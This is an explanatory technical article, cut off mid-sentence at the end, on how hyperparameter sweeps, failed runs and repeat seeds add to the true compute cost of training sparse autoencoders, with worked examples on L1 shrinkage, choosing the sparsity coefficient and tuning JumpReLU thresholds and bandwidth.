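# Hyperparameter sweeps and failed runs in the cost of training sparse autoencoders

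## What is a sparse autoencoder, and which costs does an efficiency claim count?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break each activation into a few parts that a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to use SAEs to separate those concepts in language models, and others have since scaled the method up to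 models as large as GPT-4.

Many papers since 2024 have presented a new SAE design as needing less compute to train. The figure behind such a claim usually covers one successful training run, or a single step of it. It leaves out the compute used to find good settings, the failed runs and, in careful work, the runs that repeat the result. Whether a design needs less compute depends partly on how much of this one counts.

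### Encoder, decoder and loss

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at every layer holds a vector of numbers for each token. Call one such vector $x$. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that is popular for experiments, $x$ has 768 entries. The SAE's encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from what remains:

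$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent. An SAE has far more latents than $x$ has entries. The largest SAE that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has 16 million latents. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of the active latents' directions. Researchers hope that a latent captures a feature, a concept that the model itself uses. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds almost only to apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the model mainly became less likely to predict an "s" next.

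Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, give the generic form, to which some designs add an auxiliary term:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty that grows as more latents become active, and the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token, too many to interpret, and if $\lambda$ is very high, almost no latents are active and the reconstruction is poor. The main families of SAE differ in $S$. The L1 penalty sums the sizes of the latents, which is a convenient but imperfect stand-in for the number of active latents. JumpReLU SAEs penalize that number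 directly, and TopK SAEs have no penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents.

### What L0 measures

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. Here is an invented SAE with six latents, applied to three tokens:

| Token | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 | Latent 6 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
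| bank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| flooded | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0 | 3 |

L0 is (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2. It would still be 2 if every value in the table doubled, because L0 depends only on how many values are nonzero. Real SAEs have a larger L0, but it is still tiny compared with the number of latents. For a study in which people rated latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked SAEs with an L0 near 20, 75 and 150, each with about 131,000 latents.

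The same table shows how $\lambda$ affects L0. Suppose $S$ is the number of active latents, the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the reconstructions are exact. Switching off a latent with value $v$ then adds $v^2$ to the error and reduces the penalty by $\lambda$, so the latent is worth keeping only if $v^2$ exceeds $\lambda$. At $\lambda$ = 0.01, all six activations are kept. At 0.1, the activation of 0.2 is dropped because its square is only 0.04, and L0 falls to 1.67. At 0.2, the activation of 0.4 is dropped too, and L0 falls to 1.33. In a real SAE, the directions overlap and shift during training in response to $\lambda$, so one has to train the SAE and then measure its L0.

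Latents 3 and 6 do not activate on any of the three tokens. That means little in so short a text, but a latent that never activates uses memory and compute without contributing anything. Following earlier work at Anthropic, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating.

### Runs, and two reasons to sweep

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter fixes before training, unlike the weights, which training adjusts. A run is one training of one SAE, from start to finish or failure. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes a typical run of 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, about 123 million tokens in all, which took about three hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. Someone had to choose or inherit a value for each of that run's settings, including the ratio of latents to inputs, a sparsity coefficient, a learning rate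 (the size of each adjustment), a starting threshold, a bandwidth for the threshold's gradient, and the lengths of three warm-up or decay schedules.

A sweep is a set of runs that differ in one or more settings. People run sweeps for two different reasons, which papers rarely distinguish.

Some sweeps are run to choose a setting. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, compares four L1 coefficients between 0.0001 and 0.005 and uses 0.001. The runs at the other three values were not needed after that choice. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) ran a larger search for *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*. Their Switch SAE consists of many small "expert" SAEs and a router that sends each input to one of them. It needs an extra loss term, with weight $\alpha$, to spread inputs evenly among the experts. They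 tried 11 values of $\alpha$ at each of two expert counts, for 22 runs in total, and chose $\alpha = 3$. Reconstruction error varied little with $\alpha$, which is a useful finding, but 20 of the runs used values that they then dropped.

In other cases, all the SAEs trained in a sweep are part of the result. An SAE with a low L0 is easier to interpret and one with a high L0 reconstructs better, so a fair comparison of two designs needs a curve of reconstruction quality against L0, with one SAE per point. Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept $\lambda$ or $k$ to produce such curves. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three language models, with six target L0 levels from 50 to 820. Teams also publish SAEs at several sparsity levels so that users can choose among them. Such a set might be replaced with something that takes less compute, and *Train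 One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes a single SAE that works at many levels. Still, the runs that produce these sets aren't waste, and only runs used to choose a setting are plainly overhead.

One grid can do both jobs. For their baseline with an L1 penalty, Gao and colleagues swept four learning rates and five L1 coefficients. A full grid of those values has 20 runs. The five coefficients spread the SAEs out along the trade-off curve, while the four learning rates are there so that the best can win. If one learning rate survives per coefficient, five runs end up on the curve and 15 are overhead. (They also tried two schedules for reviving dead latents, which would double the grid.)

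Another, less visible kind of choosing run finds the range of settings to sweep. In the 90-SAE comparison, the experimenters set $k$ equal to the target L0 for the TopK designs, but the designs with an L1 penalty needed a grid of coefficients that produced L0 values across the same range. The coefficients ran from 0.012 to 0.060 for the standard SAE and from 0.012 to 0.080 for a variant called the Gated SAE. A team that can't borrow such a range from earlier work has to do extra runs to find it.

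### The full bill

Machine learning has had a formula for this since before SAEs came to language models. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, wrote the cost of a result $R$ as

$$\text{Cost}(R) \propto E \cdot D \cdot H$$

where $E$ is the cost of processing one example, $D$ the size of the training set and $H$ the number of hyperparameter experiments. They observed that researchers often underreport $H$, and that most work on efficiency lowers only $E$. They also called the formula a simplification, since runs with different settings can differ in cost. For SAEs that caveat has some force. Teams tune on small SAEs and extrapolate, and a run that breaks down halfway costs half. A sum fits better than a product:

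$$C_{\text{total}} = pA + R_{\text{final}} + \sum R_{\text{choice}} + \sum R_{\text{failed}} + \sum R_{\text{seeds}}$$

$A$ is the cost of activation generation. An SAE learns from another model's activations, so that model has to be run over the training text, and $p$ is the number of times this is done. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), this cost is trivial because one pass of about 40 seconds through a very small model, Pythia-70M, produced 210,000 vectors. All later runs used the stored copy, so $p$ is 1. Storage becomes a problem at larger scale. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained SAEs on activations for 1.5 billion tokens from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose vectors have 2,304 entries. At two bytes per number, a stored copy would fill about 7 terabytes. Without one, every run incurs $A$ again, unless the team trains several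 SAEs side by side on the same stream.

Chanin's timings give some idea of how large $A$ can be. Training an SAE on 300 million Gemma tokens took about three hours. Training one on 200 million artificial vectors, which need no language model, took 20 to 30 minutes, or four to six times faster per vector. He attributes the difference to the missing language model, but the SAEs trained on artificial data also had only an eighth as many latents, which presumably explains part of it.

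$R_{\text{final}}$ is the run reported in the paper, or all the runs on the curve if the result is a curve. $R_{\text{choice}}$ covers completed runs that served only to choose settings. $R_{\text{failed}}$ covers runs that diverged or otherwise produced nothing usable, and a run that fails inside a sweep counts only here. Some failures are part of the method, because finding the largest learning rate that still converges, as Gao and colleagues did, requires trying higher rates that don't. $R_{\text{seeds}}$ covers repeats with a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights. Chanin trained each of four closely related variants with three seeds, and on several benchmark scores a different variant came out best with each seed.

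In a hypothetical project, each run takes 3 GPU-hours, including activation generation. The team tries five values of $\lambda$. One run diverges halfway, and the team keeps one of the four that finish. It then repeats the chosen setting with two new seeds. The final run uses 3 GPU-hours, the discarded runs 9, the failed run 1.5 and the repeats 6. The total is 19.5 GPU-hours, which is 6.5 times the figure for "training the SAE" if that counts only the final run.

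The sum excludes evaluation, although choosing the best run from a sweep requires some. Evaluation can take a lot of compute. In Chanin's project it took far more than training did, though that project was an audit of benchmarks.

### Which terms the claims cover

The narrowest claims concern compute per token or per training step. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, form latents by pairing up a smaller set of intermediate values. With 1,024 groups of 4 + 4 such values, the encoder computes 8,192 numbers and combines them into 16,384 latents, which halves its main computation. Across their configurations, they report over 40% fewer encoder operations for a loss of less than 1% in explained variance, a measure of reconstruction quality. The saving, which they present as a side benefit, is real,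 but it is a saving on $E$. The design also requires choosing the number of groups and how to split them. For most comparisons, Kurochkin and colleagues plot the best result over several splits (along with the spread), whereas a TopK SAE has no split to optimise. If a design uses 40% less compute per run but needs two runs where the old one needed one, it uses more compute in total.

A broader kind of claim compares loss at equal compute. Gao and colleagues plot the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of training compute, and Mudide and colleagues report that Switch SAEs often match the error of TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the compute. This is more informative than comparing compute per step, because a method that uses less compute per step may need many more steps. But it still covers only $R_{\text{final}}$. The Switch SAE comparison leaves out the search for $\alpha$,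 a hyperparameter that TopK SAEs don't have.

Activation generation is missing too, and its effect is easy to estimate. Mudide and colleagues count six operations per active SAE weight per token. With 24,576 latents on GPT-2 small, that gives about 226 million operations per token for a TopK SAE and 14 million for a Switch SAE with 16 experts. The gap is sixteenfold, though the Switch SAE reconstructs activations slightly less well. Both SAEs need activations from layer 8. The eight blocks below that point hold roughly 57 million weights, so at two operations per weight, a forward pass adds about 113 million operations per token to each total. The gap then shrinks to less than threefold. Sharing stored activations across many runs would restore much of it, as would training much wider SAEs, the case Mudide and colleagues have in mind.

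A third option is to measure time, which includes delays that a count of operations misses, such as slow memory access, but the sample can be very small. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) times training on about one million tokens, less than a hundredth of the three-hour run described earlier, and measures each model once, at a single seed. This is a reasonable test of speed, but it doesn't show how many runs a user will need.

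Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe JumpReLU SAEs as "similarly efficient to train" as plain ReLU ones because each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and the activation function treats each latent separately, whereas TopK needs a partial sort. This claim covers only the training step. It leaves out an initial hyperparameter study and a sweep over the bandwidth $\varepsilon$, a setting that plain ReLU SAEs do not have, though the paper mentions both. Leaving them out is reasonable if later users can skip the search. They may be able to, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their default values carried over quite reliably to other models and layers once they had normalised the data. But a comparison of the methods as their inventors developed them should still count the inventors' search.

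Claims about $R_{\text{choice}}$ itself are less common. Gao and colleagues claim that setting L0 directly with TopK, instead of tuning an L1 coefficient, simplifies comparison and allows "rapid iteration". Stevens recommends TopK for the same reason in *Training SAEs*, a practitioner's guide last updated in November 2025. Neither gives the number of runs or GPU-hours saved, and Gao and colleagues still swept the learning rate.

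## Why does the L1 coefficient have to be searched for?

The L1 coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of activation adds to the loss. It affects the number of active latents (L0) only indirectly, but researchers usually have a target L0, such as 64, and need the $\lambda$ that produces it. No formula gives that value in advance, because it depends on the size of the activations, the layer they come from, the number of latents and the length of training. Unless the code adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training, researchers have to find it by trial and error.

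### Shrinkage

Suppose again that the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles. If the correct value of a latent is $v$, training with an L1 penalty looks for the value $f \geq 0$ that minimises

$$(v - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

The minimum is at $f = v - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $v$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The penalty therefore switches off weak latents, but it also subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every latent that stays on, a side effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which $\lambda = 1$ and a latent that should have the value 1 settles at 1/2, even though a perfect reconstruction was possible.

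In the invented six-latent SAE from the previous section, $\lambda = 1$ sets the activations of 0.4 and 0.2 to zero, which lowers L0 from 2 to 1.33. It also reduces each of the other four activations by 0.5, which is a sixth of the largest, 3.0, but most of the smallest, 0.7.

A higher $\lambda$ degrades even the latents that stay active, because it shrinks their activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured this shrinkage on Google's Gemma-7B by calculating how much an SAE's reconstructions would have to be enlarged to best fit the originals. For one attention layer, they had to be enlarged by about 12% at $\lambda$ = 0.00001, where L0 was 330, and 40% at $\lambda$ = 0.00009, where L0 was 11. Enlarging them after training only partly fixes the problem. In a one-layer model, the team froze a trained SAE's directions and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the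 shrinkage but closed only a small part of the performance gap with their Gated SAE, which suggests that the L1 penalty had also led to worse directions. Someone who has set $\lambda$ too high therefore has to retrain the SAE.

### The decoder loophole

An SAE can lower its L1 penalty without changing its output. If every latent halves and every decoder column doubles in length, $\hat{x}$ is the same as before but the penalty is half as large. Training can repeat this rescaling until the penalty is close to zero and $\lambda$ has almost no effect on sparsity, with just as many latents active as before.

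One fix is to keep every decoder column at length one, as Cunningham and colleagues did for this reason. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, rescale the columns at every step. They also remove the part of the gradient that points along each column, because the rescaling would otherwise interfere with their optimiser, Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

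The other repair leaves the columns free and multiplies each latent by the length of its column:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i} \rVert_2$$

Halving a latent and doubling its column now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024), a set of informal research notes, introduced this penalty as part of a new training recipe, and the team believed it was the most important change from their previous recipe. After training, they move the column lengths into the encoder, which gives an SAE with the same outputs and columns of length one.

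For columns of length one the two penalties are equal, so a value of $\lambda$ has roughly the same meaning under either repair. It may not if the penalty is defined slightly differently. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) follows Anthropic's approach, but its formula multiplies each latent by the sum of the absolute values of its column's entries instead of the column's length. For a column with 768 entries, that sum can be up to about 28 times the length, so a $\lambda$ chosen for the length-based formula could make the penalty far too strong in Karvonen's.

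### Why the same λ gives different L0

The simplest reason is that the right coefficient depends on the scale of the model's activations. If one model's activations are twice as large as another's, the squared error is four times as large but the L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the error. With every value doubled in the six-latent example, $\lambda = 1$ switches off one activation instead of two, and L0 is 1.67 instead of 1.33. Getting L0 back to 1.33 takes $\lambda = 2$.

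The scale of the activations is easy to correct for, but L0 still varies a lot afterwards. In their plain L1 runs on Gemma-7B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the average length of the activation vectors so that settings would transfer better. This cancels the effect of scale exactly, since the error and the penalty then grow in proportion. The table gives the L0 of nine of these SAEs, all trained with the same $\lambda$ (0.00003), learning rate (0.00075) and number of latents. Its columns are for SAEs trained on the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads and adds to), the MLP (the layer's block of neurons) and the attention heads (which move information between tokens).

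| Layer | Residual stream | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 15 | 55 |
| 13 | 29 | 81 | 69 |
| 20 | 39 | 57 | 50 |

The highest value is more than five times the lowest. Dead latents probably explain some of the spread, because the share of latents still alive ranged from under 9% to nearly 100%. But that doesn't help someone choose $\lambda$, because the team found latent death unpredictable too.

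The learning rate also affects L0, but not in a consistent direction. When it rose from 0.00075 to 0.001 at the same $\lambda$, L0 fell from 81 to 45 on the MLP of layer 13 but rose from 29 to 39 on the residual stream of the same layer. It therefore makes sense to search over $\lambda$ and the learning rate together.

Width and training length also affect the L0 that a given $\lambda$ produces. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty by less than 1%, while L0 fell by 30%. L0 can change this much because a weakly active latent adds little to the L1 penalty but counts in full towards L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues observe that plain L1 SAEs tend to have many such latents, which contribute little to the reconstruction. Tuning $\lambda$ on short runs with few latents takes the least compute, but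 the resulting value may give a different L0 in the full-size run.

### Interpolating towards a target

Here is an invented search for an SAE with an L0 of 64. A run at $\lambda$ = 0.002 gives an L0 of 150, and a run at $\lambda$ = 0.01 gives 30. L0 tends to fall by a similar proportion each time $\lambda$ grows by a given factor, so it makes sense to draw a straight line between the two points on logarithmic scales:

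$$\lambda = 0.002 \times \left(\frac{0.01}{0.002}\right)^{\frac{\ln(150/64)}{\ln(150/30)}} \approx 0.0047$$

(A straight line on ordinary scales would give 0.0077, where the logarithmic line predicts an L0 of only 39.) The researcher still has to train a third SAE, at 0.0047. If its L0 is 71 and that is too far from the target of 64, interpolating between the third run and the one at 0.01 suggests a fourth run near 0.0051. At 3 GPU-hours per run, the search has then used 12 GPU-hours to produce one SAE that takes 3 to train.

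In the Gemma-7B results, such a line predicts L0 more accurately in some cases than in others. For the attention SAEs at layer 20, a line through the runs at $\lambda$ = 0.000015 and 0.00005 predicts an L0 of 53 at 0.00003, and the actual L0 was 50. For the residual stream SAEs at the same layer, a line through the runs at 0.00001 and 0.00004 predicts 76 at 0.00002, but the actual L0 was 49. L0 there even rose from 39 to 46 when $\lambda$ increased from 0.00003 to 0.00004, probably because the share of live latents jumped from 36% to almost 100% between those two runs. Interpolation also can't remove some of the noise between runs. Two MLP runs at layer 20 with the same listed settings ended with L0s of 68 and 76.

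Some L0 targets may be unreachable. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to compare groups of SAEs with a single, wider SAE of similar L0. They found it impractical to match the L0 of a group with averaged outputs, even with a very small sparsity coefficient, so they matched a different kind of group instead.

Comparing SAE designs at a fixed L0 doesn't always require training an SAE at exactly that L0. Gao and colleagues estimated the reconstruction error by interpolating between the L1 runs they already had. But interpolation only estimates the error, so someone who wants to study the latents of an SAE with an L0 of 64 still has to train one.

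### How projects have searched

Cunningham and colleagues varied $\lambda$ at a single learning rate. Each run took less than an hour on one Nvidia A40 GPU, so a sweep was practical. They found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, with no bend in the curve to indicate a best value. For their interpretability tests, they used $\lambda$ values of 0.00086 for SAEs on the residual stream and 0.00032 for those on MLP layers.

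Some later projects have searched over $\lambda$ and the learning rate together. Beattie and colleagues, who trained SAEs on an image model, list six values for one setting and four for the other, which makes 24 runs per configuration if they tried every combination. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also worked with images and used five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and five L1 coefficients from 0.00003 to 0.003. They trained SAEs separately for 11 datasets, so with a full grid of 25 runs for each, the total could have been as many as 275. Many of those runs would have been tiny. The smallest dataset has 2,820 training images, and 25 runs of 200 passes over it use about 14 million vectors, roughly a ninth as many as the three-hour language-model run described earlier. The same grid would be expensive with hundreds of millions of language-model activations.

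A grid search needs a rule for choosing the best value, and the obvious rules don't work well for $\lambda$. The training loss includes $\lambda$, so losses at different coefficients are not comparable, as Anthropic notes. Its researchers ultimately choose the coefficients that give the most useful latents for later analysis. Gong and colleagues chose by reconstruction error on held-out data. This is sensible for the learning rate, but a lower $\lambda$ allows more active latents and so usually reduces the error. The rule therefore favours the lowest values in the grid, and the researcher's choice of where the range begins may determine the sparsity.

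Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting the SAE whose individual latents best predicted labelled objects in images. This criterion comes from outside the training loss, but it doesn't control L0. The selected standard SAE had an L0 of 379, while the selected Matryoshka SAE, which has a nested design, had an L0 of 6.5. Gadgil and colleagues swept hyperparameters and kept the setting whose explained variance was closest to 90%. For their plain ReLU SAE, the chosen setting averaged 87.5% over five runs. A reconstruction target thus needs the same kind of search as an L0 target, since both quantities are outcomes of training.

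### What normalisation and published defaults save

The best reply to all this is that few people need to start from nothing. Anthropic's 2024 recipe multiplies all activations by one constant, chosen so that their average length is $\sqrt{n}$ for vectors with $n$ entries. The aim is for the same $\lambda$ to mean the same thing for language models of different sizes. The recommended default is $\lambda = 5$, which training reaches by a steady rise from zero over the first 5% of steps. The notes include results for three sets of activations from small models, with 131,072 latents in every SAE:

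| Activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, MLP | 100 | 39 | 20 |
| Four-layer model, MLP | 264 | 70 | 26 |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 82 | 33 | 9 |

At the default, L0 runs from 33 to 70. Interpolating within each row gives an L0 of 64 at a $\lambda$ of about 3.1, 5.3 and 2.6, so the right coefficient varies by a factor of only two, while Gong and colleagues' grid covered a factor of 100. A team that starts at 5 and corrects once or twice could plausibly get close to its target. That would be a real saving, but three sets of activations from very small models are weak evidence about larger ones. The size of the correction is also harder to predict than the starting point, because raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by five in the first row and by nine or ten in the others.

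The default also works only if the rest of the loss is the same. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of entries in the vector as well as by the average length, and their coefficients for plain L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B are mostly below 0.0001. Neither those values nor Anthropic's default of 5 would be useful in the other setup.

Changing the reconstruction term causes the same difficulty. Karvonen ends training with a short phase that adds a second error term, which measures how much the language model's predictions change when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. The ratio between the two errors varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, the layer and whether he had normalised the activations, so an unscaled second term could have made the existing $\lambda$ far too weak or too strong. He rescales the new term on every batch to equal the old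 one and halves their sum, which keeps the total at its former size. The $\lambda$ from the main phase then remains valid without another search, and there is no extra weight to tune.

Defaults can also go out of date. In a later update from Anthropic, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues describe a new setup in which each latent has a learned threshold. They offer it as a starting point for other groups and say they haven't extensively tested all of its choices. The recommendation of $\lambda = 5$ was for the older loss, so a team that adopts the new one can't assume the same value will work.

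## What tuning do JumpReLU thresholds and the estimator bandwidth add?

JumpReLU SAEs avoid the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, but they have two settings that an L1 SAE lacks: the starting value of each latent's threshold and a bandwidth that controls how the thresholds learn. Researchers still need to choose the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. The amount of extra tuning depends on whether published defaults work on a new model, and published bandwidths range from 0.001 to 2.

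### A threshold for each latent

Call the encoder's output for one latent, before the activation function, its pre-activation $z$. The ReLU function in an L1 SAE keeps every positive $z$ and sets the rest to zero. The trouble is that $z$ is often slightly positive when the concept is absent. Training can remove these false positives by lowering the latent's bias, but that also lowers its value on every input where the concept is present. JumpReLU gives each latent a separate cut-off $\theta$ and leaves anything above it unchanged:

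$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

The step function $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. With $\theta = 0.5$, a pre-activation of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 2.1 stays unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, train them with a penalty on the number of active latents:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i H(z_i - \theta_i)$$

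The penalty adds $\lambda$ for each active latent, whether its value is 0.6 or 6, so it doesn't shrink active values. But the gradient of a count is zero almost everywhere, so the encoder's weights get no gradient from the penalty. They learn only to reconstruct, and the thresholds alone have to make the SAE sparse.

### Why the threshold has a gradient only on average

Suppose a latent has $z$ = 0.4 on some token and its threshold $\theta$ is 0.3. Raising $\theta$ to 0.31 changes nothing, because the latent stays on with the same value. The loss stays flat until $\theta$ passes 0.4, and then the loss jumps. So for a single example, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\theta$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

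Averaged over many examples, the loss changes smoothly. Let $p(\theta)$ be the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ switches the latent off on a share $p(\theta)\,\delta$ of examples. Each of those examples saves $\lambda$ and adds some reconstruction error. If the decoder's directions have length one and are at right angles, and the reconstructions are otherwise exact, the added error is $\theta^2$. The gradient of the average loss is then

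$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta} = (\theta^2 - \lambda)\, p(\theta)$$

which is zero at the best threshold, $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$. This matches the rule from the first section that an activation is worth keeping only if its square exceeds $\lambda$.

Directions overlap in a real SAE, so the added error isn't simply $\theta^2$. In the general formula, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace it with the average, over examples where $z$ equals $\theta$, of

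$$I(x) = 2\theta\, d \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. (At the threshold itself they count the latent as half on, which gives $\theta^2$ again in the simple case.)

### Counting examples in a window

Almost no example in a batch has a pre-activation exactly equal to $\theta$, so the gradient has to come from examples nearby. Kernel density estimation, a standard statistical method, estimates a density at a point by counting the samples in a window around it. For a window of width $\varepsilon$ centred on $\theta$ and a batch of $N$ examples, the estimate of the gradient is

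$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{x \text{ in window}} \big( I(x) - \lambda \big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the bandwidth. Training software computes gradients with the chain rule, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues replace two derivatives to make it produce this sum. Inside the window, they set the derivative with respect to $\theta$ to $-\theta/\varepsilon$ for JumpReLU and $-1/\varepsilon$ for the step function, and both are zero outside it. This kind of substitute gradient is called a straight-through estimator.

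The derivative of the squared error with respect to the latent's value is $-2\,d \cdot (x - \hat{x})$, which equals $-I(x)/\theta$. Multiplying by $-\theta/\varepsilon$ gives $I(x)/\varepsilon$, and the penalty adds $-\lambda/\varepsilon$, so each example in the window contributes $(I(x) - \lambda)/\varepsilon$. Averaging these contributions over the batch gives the sum above.

In the simple case where directions are at right angles, an example just above the threshold has no reconstruction error and contributes $-\lambda/\varepsilon$, which pushes the threshold up. An example just below has its latent switched off, so $I(x)$ is about $2\theta^2$. At the best threshold, this example contributes $+\lambda/\varepsilon$, which pushes the threshold down by the same amount, so the two pushes balance and the threshold settles there.

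With a small $\varepsilon$, too few examples fall in the window for the pushes to balance reliably. If the density at the threshold is 0.5, the bandwidth 0.001 and the batch 4,096, the window contains an average of 4,096 × 0.5 × 0.001, or about two examples. When there are two, half the time they land on the same side and move a threshold that should not have moved. About one batch in eight has no examples in the window. Widening the window to 0.1 would bring in about 200 examples and cut the relative noise by a factor of ten.

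A large $\varepsilon$ makes the estimate steadier but biased, because it includes examples some distance from the threshold. Those below the threshold have smaller pre-activations, so the estimate understates the error from switching activations off. If pre-activations are spread evenly across the window, the opposing pushes on the threshold balance where $\theta^2 - \theta\varepsilon/4 = \lambda$. For $\lambda$ = 0.01, the best threshold is 0.1. A bandwidth of 0.001 shifts it by about a tenth of a percent, but a bandwidth of 0.2 raises it to 0.128, and the SAE then switches off some activations that were worth keeping.

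*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, describes both problems from its own sweeps. Large bandwidths gave good sparsity but worse reconstruction. Small ones made the gradient so noisy that the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs didn't become sparse.

Tuning the bandwidth $\varepsilon$ takes more than one run per value because $\varepsilon$ affects L0 as well as reconstruction. Two SAEs with the same $\lambda$ and different bandwidths will usually end at different L0s, so a fair comparison needs a short trade-off curve for each bandwidth. Four bandwidths with three values of $\lambda$ each would take 12 runs, before any search over the starting threshold.

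The shape of the window, at least, doesn't seem to need a search. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a rectangle, which weights all examples inside it equally, and got similar trade-off curves with other common shapes.

### The starting threshold

The threshold's gradient is proportional to the density of pre-activations at the threshold, so training can move the threshold only when there are pre-activations nearby. If the threshold starts above all of them, the latent never activates and the estimator's window is empty. If it starts very low, it has to increase a lot during training.

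Thresholds can take longer to rise than a short run lasts. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of $\theta$ with the Adam optimiser, whose average step is at most roughly the learning rate, which they set to 0.00007. Raising a threshold a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, increases its logarithm by 4.6 and takes about 66,000 steps. At their batch size, that is 270 million tokens, more than twice the length of the three-hour run in the first section. A short pilot run is a risky way to choose JumpReLU settings because it may end before the thresholds have settled.

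The two new settings also interact. If the threshold $\theta$ is less than half the bandwidth $\varepsilon$, the estimator's window extends below zero and can include negative pre-activations, which would bias the estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added a step to their code to prevent this.

### Google DeepMind's recipe

Rajamanoharan and colleagues swept the bandwidth and chose 0.001, and they also used 0.001 as the starting threshold. Both values assume that the activations have been scaled to a mean squared length of one. They also found that less momentum (the share of past gradients that Adam carries into each step) gave slightly better trade-off curves, and they turned it off.

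In practice, a window this narrow catches even fewer examples than the two per batch in the illustration. In a forum discussion under the announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs + Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a member of the team wrote that hardly any activations fall inside it, even for the most frequent latents. According to the discussion, training still works because each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches and more momentum should both reduce the noise, but they didn't help much.

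This explanation implies that the recipe depends on long training. If a latent has a density of 0.02 at its threshold, about one example falls in its window every 12 batches. That gives about 160,000 examples over the 8 billion tokens that Rajamanoharan and colleagues used for each SAE in their main comparison, and about 2,500 over the 123 million tokens of the three-hour run.

The same team member suspected that a single bandwidth is too narrow for some latents and too wide for others, but giving each latent its own bandwidth would require a reliable way to adapt it during training. The problem may be worse at high L0. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that JumpReLU thresholds vary more from latent to latent as L0 rises. But the paper also suggests this variation as one reason JumpReLU seems to handle high L0 better than BatchTopK, a variant of TopK.

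### Anthropic's recipe

The January 2025 update from Anthropic uses the same activation function with a bandwidth of 2 and a different loss. In place of the count of active latents, it has the penalty

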